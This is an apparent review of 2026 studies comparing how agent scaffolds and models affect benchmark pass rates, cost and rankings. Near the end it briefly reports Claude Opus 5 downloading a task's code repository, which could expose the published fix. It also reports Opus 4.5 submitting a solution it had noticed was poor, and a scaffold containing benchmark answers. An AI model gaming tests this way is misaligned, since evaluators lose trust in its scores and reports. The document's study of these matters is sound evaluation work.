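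In *Just a Wrapper?*, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues reanalysed the leaderboard in 2026, when it covered 18 models. They converted each accuracy *p* to ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), a scale on which a rise from 94% to 95% counts almost five times as much as a rise from 50% to 51%. They predicted this number from the benchmark and the cost of the run, which together explained about half the variation. Adding a term for each scaffold improved the prediction more than adding a term for each model.

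They also found that the specialist scaffold could be about 100 times cheaper than the generalist at a given accuracy. This figure compares each scaffold's frontier, the best accuracy that any model reached at each cost, so the cheap result and the expensive one can come from different models. With the same model, the generalist scaffold was usually cheaper, so a company that keeps its model should not expect savings anywhere near this size.

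The regression probably favours scaffolds as well. Stronger models tend to cost more, so the cost term accounts for part of the difference between models. Most specialist scaffolds also ran on a single benchmark, so each scaffold's term only has to fit that benchmark, while a model's term has to fit all the benchmarks.

Changing the scaffold also changed how models ranked. On GAIA, the general-assistant benchmark, Gundlach and colleagues measured a Kendall's τ of 0.17 between rankings, which means that only about 58% of pairs of models kept their order. On SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, the rankings mostly held. Some of the reshuffling is probably due to chance, since models with similar scores swap places easily.

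### Studies that found small differences

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models with three scaffolds on 642 repaired software tasks. Mini-swe-agent gives the model only a command line and stops any command after 30 seconds. Pi and OpenCode add tools for reading, searching and editing files. The table shows the share of tasks solved.

| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
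|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

The task explained 32% of the variation in results, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. Almost all of the remaining 65% was variation between attempts that none of these factors explains. The scaffold had a larger effect on one model's token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent, while GLM-5.3 used about the same number in all three scaffolds.

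*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger comparison, using everyday tasks for a personal assistant, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records. An agent passes only if it meets every correctness and safety requirement. The December version covers 84,600 attempts with 19 models and five scaffolds. Average pass rates ranged from 18.8% to 62.5% across models, but only from 42.2% to 44.7% across scaffolds. The best and worst scaffolds for a typical model were 8.3 points apart. Several of the researchers maintain OpenClaw, one of the scaffolds, but there is no sign that this affected the ranking, since OpenClaw came third.

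Safety also depended mostly on the model. The share of attempts that broke at least one safety requirement ranged from 9.4% to 26.1% across models, and from 16.1% to 18.1% across scaffolds.

Vats and Golev tested two models with different scaffolds on 50 tasks in Terminal-Bench Pro, a set of command-line problems. Scores differed by up to 8 points between scaffolds, but with so few tasks, most of these gaps could be chance.

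The research organisation METR reached a similar result in February 2026. It measures a model's time horizon, which is roughly the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR had been using its own scaffolds, a plain ReAct loop for Claude Opus 4.5 and Triframe for GPT-5. Triframe generates several possible actions at each step and carries out the highest rated. Critics suspected that the companies' own products would do better, so METR tested Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex. Claude Code beat the plain loop in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Quadrupling the token budget for Claude Code barely changed its result.

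### Putting the studies on the same scale

The 0.3% figure describes single attempts that either pass or fail. Most of the variation between these attempts comes from the task and from chance, which makes every other factor look small. Even the model accounts for only 2.7% of the variation, although Inkling's success rate was about 8 percentage points lower than the other two models'.

It is more useful to average each combination of model and scaffold over all tasks first, and then ask why the averages differ. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, did this for medical work such as calculating risk scores, finding facts in long patient histories and resolving insurance denials. They ran five open models in five scaffolds on 107 tasks, three times each. The average score of model *m* in scaffold *h* splits into four parts:

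*y*ₘₕ = μ + αₘ + βₕ + γₘₕ.

Here μ is the overall average, αₘ is how much better or worse the model is than average, βₕ is the same for the scaffold, and γₘₕ is how well the two fit together. The scaffold's share of the variation is the sum of the β² and γ² terms divided by the sum of the α², β² and γ² terms. Wang and colleagues also count variation between repeated runs in the total, and they found that the scaffold's share was about a quarter.

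The published results of the other two studies are detailed enough to repeat this calculation.

| Comparison | Models | Scaffolds | Share due to the scaffold and its fit with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 3 | 3 | 20% |
| MedicalHarness | 5 | 5 | about 25% |
| ShellBench, models run in all five scaffolds | 18 | 5 | 6% |
| ShellBench, five best models | 5 | 5 | 80% |

On this scale, the coding study and the medical study agree closely. The two ShellBench rows show how much the result depends on which models are compared. The choice of model matters a great deal across all 18 models, which range from very cheap to the best available. The five best models average between 58.7% and 62.5%, so the scaffold accounts for most of the remaining difference among them. Chance adds a little to the scaffold's share in every row.

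Even the general advantage of one scaffold over another is small in ShellBench. Nearly all of the scaffold's share comes from γ, the fit between a particular model and scaffold. For example, all five OpenAI models scored lowest in Claude Code, where GPT-6.1 Sol scored 53.2%, compared with 64.7% in a scaffold called Hermes. A company therefore can't find the right scaffold by looking up which one is best on average.

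### Weak baselines

The generalist scaffold on the leaderboard was probably a weak starting point. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that their results are entirely relative to it, and that a baseline without tools would have made the other scaffolds look even better. In contrast, the scaffolds in ShellBench and SWE-Bench Pro V2 are products or tools that many people already use, and METR compared those products with scaffolds it had used for some time.

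A scaffold can also be a poor match for the task it was built for. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) corrected CORE-Bench Hard and reran it with newer models on 39 tasks. The reruns used CORE-Agent, the specialist scaffold for this benchmark, and three general coding scaffolds.

| Model | CORE-Agent | Maker's scaffold | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 94.9% (Codex) | 84.6% |
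| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 92.3% (Claude Code) | 82.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.1% | 89.7% (Claude Code) | 82.1% |

GPT-5.4 solved 17 more tasks in Codex than in CORE-Agent, which is far too many to be chance. Its reasoning effort was higher in OpenCode than in either of those scaffolds, however. Opus 4.6 did best in the scaffold where GPT-5.4 did worst, but it solved only three more tasks there than in Claude Code. The failures also differed by scaffold. In CORE-Agent, 14 of 26 failures came from calculating the wrong quantity. In OpenCode, most failures came from agents running out of time while trying to fix problems, being unable to install the software they needed, or giving up.

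Some of the largest gaps in ShellBench come from attempts that produced nothing usable. Muse Wonder Full, a model from Meta, scored 56.0% in Pi and 38.1% in Claude Code. It failed every requirement in 18.9% of its attempts in Claude Code and in none in Pi. Koc and colleagues treat such failures as a sign that the agent delivered no work. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in medicine, where scaffolds usually differed more in how often the agent answered than in accuracy on the questions answered under every scaffold. This helps buyers because missing answers are easy to notice and often have a simple technical cause.

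The evidence therefore suggests that weak or badly matched scaffolds are a major cause of the disagreement. When all the scaffolds are mature, the same model's score usually varies by less than 10 points across them, and occasionally by as much as 18. When one is a poor match, the gap can exceed 40 points.

### Pass rate or cost

The regression by Gundlach and colleagues measures an agent's accuracy relative to its cost, while SWE-Bench Pro V2's 0.3% does not take cost into account. Two scaffolds with the same pass rate but very different costs would therefore be far apart in the regression and look identical in SWE-Bench Pro V2's analysis.

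When the model was held fixed in ShellBench, the most expensive scaffold typically cost about three times as much per attempt as the cheapest, and up to eight times as much with two DeepSeek models. The choice of model made a much larger difference, with average costs ranging from about 1 cent to $1.10 per attempt. Three combinations of model and scaffold with similar pass rates illustrate this.

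| Model and scaffold | Pass rate | Cost per attempt | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenClaw | 62.4% | $1.94 | $3.11 |
| GPT-6 Astra in Pi | 65.3% | $0.60 | $0.92 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol in Pi | 62.6% | $0.10 | $0.16 |

Changing the scaffold cut the cost per solved task by about two thirds, and changing the model then cut it by more than 80%. Koc and colleagues estimated these costs from token counts and list prices, so actual bills may differ.

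The 40-fold difference in tokens that Vats and Golev report is probably much too high. Goose, the scaffold that used the fewest tokens, used about 28,000 per solved task with Qwen 3.6 Plus, or roughly 13,500 per attempt. Attempts averaged 18 turns, so Goose used only 750 tokens per turn. An agent that resends its whole record to the model on every call could hardly use so few. Goose reports only a single total, which may count each piece of text once instead of every time it is sent. Vats and Golev list token accounting as one likely contributor to the gap, though they consider the 40-fold ratio robust. The other two scaffolds report comparable counts, which differ by a factor of 1.4 to 1.8.

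Cost therefore explains part of the disagreement, but the studies that measured it carefully found that it varied about twofold to eightfold with the same model, not a hundredfold.

### The kind of work and the age of the models

Scaffolds may matter less in coding because developers train models heavily on coding tasks, often with a command line, so the models already know how to use simple tools. GLM-5.3's results fit this explanation. Its pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro V2 varied by less than 1 point between scaffolds, while Yao and colleagues found that its rate of full marks on the general work tasks in Harness-Bench varied by 13.5 points. In MedicalHarness, Gemma4-26B correctly answered 49% of questions about long patient histories in a scaffold called ZeroClaw and 77% in Codex.

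However, GLM-5.3 solved about 96% of the coding tasks in every scaffold, which left little room for a difference between scaffolds. The two studies also used different scaffolds and scoring rules. CORE-Bench, which involves running research code, produced one of the largest gaps. The data don't yet separate the effect of the kind of work from the effects of task difficulty and how well each scaffold suits the tasks. *Harness or Model?* found opposite effects for two kinds of coding, so "coding" may be too broad a category.

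Newer models can be as sensitive to the scaffold as the leaderboard's original models, which date from 2025 or earlier, so the age of those models doesn't explain the large effects. Starace found a gap of 14 to 28 points with Claude Opus 4.7 on GAIA, depending on how one counts crashed attempts. In the CORE-Bench results above, the three scaffolds were 8 points apart with Opus 4.5 and 18 points apart with Opus 4.6. These gaps amount to three and seven tasks, and the reasoning settings differed, so they don't show that sensitivity is growing. They make it unlikely, however, that newer models are automatically immune to scaffold effects.

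The leaderboard's finding about reasoning effort seems out of date. In ShellBench, 18 of 19 models scored higher at their highest effort setting than at their lowest, with a typical gain of about 10 points. The exception was Gemini 4 Carbon, which lost 4.1 points.

### Scaffolds used outside their purpose

*AutoLab* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents working but slow programs, or weakly trained models, and several hours to improve them. It tested four models in three scaffolds on 25 of the tasks. Agents score 0 for matching the starting version and, on speed tasks, 0.5 for matching a human expert.

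One of the scaffolds, mini-swe-agent, was designed for fixing a bug and then stopping. Agents using it submitted their work too early, so Xu and colleagues rewrote its instructions, telling them to keep optimising and not to submit the first version that passed. With the new instructions, Kimi K2.6 scored 0.64 in mini-swe-agent, compared with 0.21 in another scaffold, pi-mono. That difference is as large as the gap between the best and nearly the worst models in the benchmark.

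Xu and colleagues rewrote the instructions for only one of the three scaffolds, so the new prompt may account for much of the 0.43 difference. The persistent scaffold also cost $2.05 per attempt, compared with $0.40 in pi-mono. GPT-5.4 did not benefit, scoring slightly less in the modified mini-swe-agent than in the benchmark's default scaffold. It scored 0.50 in pi-mono, by far the highest of the four models there. Xu and colleagues suggest that repeated attempts help models that can't find a good solution at once, which would explain why the weaker models gained more.

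METR saw milder signs of the same problem. Codex and Claude Code are designed mainly for people who check in on the agent as it works, while METR's tests run without a user. GPT-5 in Codex often ended its work by offering to do more if the user wanted. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes noticed at the last step of its plan that its solution was poor and submitted it anyway.

These cases show that using a scaffold for the wrong job can hurt an agent's performance, but it is unclear how much of the disagreement between studies this explains. Comparing the original and modified versions of mini-swe-agent on the same tasks would help answer that.

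### Will stronger models make scaffolds unnecessary?

Some researchers expect scaffolds to matter less as models improve. The strongest evidence is that engineers have already removed some parts, such as the "think" tool, which became redundant because newer models reason between steps on their own. METR's plain loop also performed about as well as products that companies had put far more work into.

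*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) tested a simple single-agent scaffold on four coding benchmarks without adjusting it for individual tasks. In 61 of 66 cases, the models matched or beat their makers' published scores, within the margin of error. The scaffold returned tool results faithfully, showed the model exactly what each edit had changed, and adapted its tools to each model family's tendencies. This suggests that an agent needs few steps and roles but still needs a well-designed interface.

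Weaker models may also depend more on their scaffold, as *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) reports from Harness-Bench. Inkling, the weakest of the three models on SWE-Bench Pro V2, was the only one whose pass rate changed by more than 2 points between scaffolds. On ShellBench, however, the typical gap between the best and worst scaffold was slightly larger for the five strongest models (9.6 points) than for all the models (8.3 points). None of the five scored close to 100%, so there was room for a difference to appear.

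Gundlach and colleagues expect scaffolds to stay as important as they are now or become more so. They argue that companies will use more computing power to design scaffolds, and that a company can train its model inside its own scaffold while adjusting the scaffold to the model. Outsiders can't easily copy this, so Gundlach and colleagues think scaffolds will help the largest AI companies more than small ones. They present this as speculation, and their data cover too short a period to show whether scaffolds have improved.

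There is some evidence that training ties a model to a scaffold. *Finding the Right Fit* describes Polar, a system that uses reinforcement learning to train a model through an existing scaffold. One model gained 0.6 points in Qwen Code, its maker's own scaffold, and 22.6 points in Codex, probably because its maker had already trained it to work in Qwen Code, while Codex was unfamiliar. Training can therefore remove much of the disadvantage of an unfamiliar scaffold, but only for a company that can change the model's weights.

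In ShellBench, however, the makers' own scaffolds had no clear advantage. Of the eight models from OpenAI and Anthropic, only GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the lowest-scoring model from each company, did best in their maker's scaffold. GPT-6 Astra did as well in Hermes as in Codex, and Claude Fable 5.2 did better in Hermes than in Claude Code. The tasks were everyday errands, so this may not hold for coding, which both companies designed these scaffolds for.

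A scaffold can raise an agent's average score without extending what it can do. In *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026), the small model Qwen3-8B with an optimised scaffold beat the 32-billion-parameter version with the original scaffold on HotpotQA, a set of questions that combine several facts. But the agent was less able to solve the harder problems with the optimised scaffold than with the original. A company could mistake the higher average for an improvement in ability, especially if most of its test tasks are easy.

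Comparisons between general-purpose scaffolds also give little evidence of the value of one that a company builds for a particular job. In ShellBench's restaurant task, agents had to name the files behind their decision. They picked the right restaurant in 828 of 846 attempts, but only 220 attempts passed, and 518 failed solely because the agent had not named the required files. None of the five scaffolds includes a check for this requirement, since it applies to one task. If a check had fixed every such failure, the pass rate would have risen from 26% to 87%. Many professional tasks have similar requirements, such as citing a page number for each figure, and a stronger model may still overlook them.

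Stronger models will most likely remove the need for some parts of scaffolds but not others. Better training can fix the weakness that a reminder to think before acting makes up for, but training on public data can't provide a connection to a company's database or a rule that only its staff know. The evidence for this is indirect. A direct test would run the same scaffolds, with the same settings, on several generations of models, and the small CORE-Bench comparison of Opus 4.5 and 4.6 is only a rough version of that test.

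### Choosing a scaffold

A company that has already built an agent into its systems, with permissions, logs and connections to its own data, should usually keep that scaffold and compare models inside it. A public leaderboard that uses a different scaffold is a rough guide at best. *When Agents Fail* (2026) found that the ranking of scaffolds changes with both the model and the benchmark, so the best choice for other work may be wrong for the company.

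Testing several scaffolds makes sense when the leading models are close together, when running costs are high, or when the model and scaffold come from different makers. Someone who wants to know the most a model can do, for example to judge whether it is dangerous, should also test several and take the best result. Gundlach and colleagues likewise advise people who run leaderboards to fix the scaffold when predicting ordinary use and to test several when measuring the maximum. The best scaffold then needs another test on held-out tasks.

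A buyer who has not yet chosen a scaffold can limit the cost of testing by first comparing a wide range of models in one mature scaffold, since most of the difference in ShellBench came from the model. The buyer can then try the best two or three models in several scaffolds, at more than one level of reasoning effort. Testing three models in three scaffolds at two effort levels, with 50 tasks and three attempts at each, takes 2,700 attempts. At 50 cents each, that is $1,350 before grading. This test would reveal a scaffold that often produces no answer or costs three times as much as another. It would not reliably detect a gap of three or four points, so when results are that close, the buyer can choose on cost or convenience.

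### What to report with a score

A score measures a model, a scaffold and a reasoning setting together, so reports should list all three beside it, with their versions. Dan and colleagues report results this way. The reasoning setting sometimes matters as much as the scaffold. GPT-6.2 Astra's ShellBench score, for example, rose from 50.5% at its lowest setting to 66.4% at its highest.

Readers also need to know the limits on time, turns and network access. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, Gemini 3.8 Flash reached the 50-minute limit in 78 attempts, and 65 of those passed because the grader accepted the code as it stood at the deadline. Before the researchers cut off network access, Claude Opus 5 downloaded the task's own code repository in 25 of 642 attempts, which could have given it the published fix.

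A scaffold can contain answers to the benchmark it is tested on. Kapoor and colleagues found that a scaffold for τ-bench's airline tasks included real benchmark tasks among the worked examples in its instructions. They found this only by examining trajectories after paying for the runs, and they dropped the scaffold from their analysis.

Besides the pass rate and its interval, a useful report gives the cost per solved task, the time per attempt and the share of attempts with no answer, and it describes the failures. In the Terminal-Bench Pro study, OpenCode and OpenHands had identical pass rates with both models, but OpenCode tended to run out of time, while OpenHands more often submitted wrong work. An office can give an unanswered task to a person, but someone has to check every OpenHands answer to find the wrong ones.
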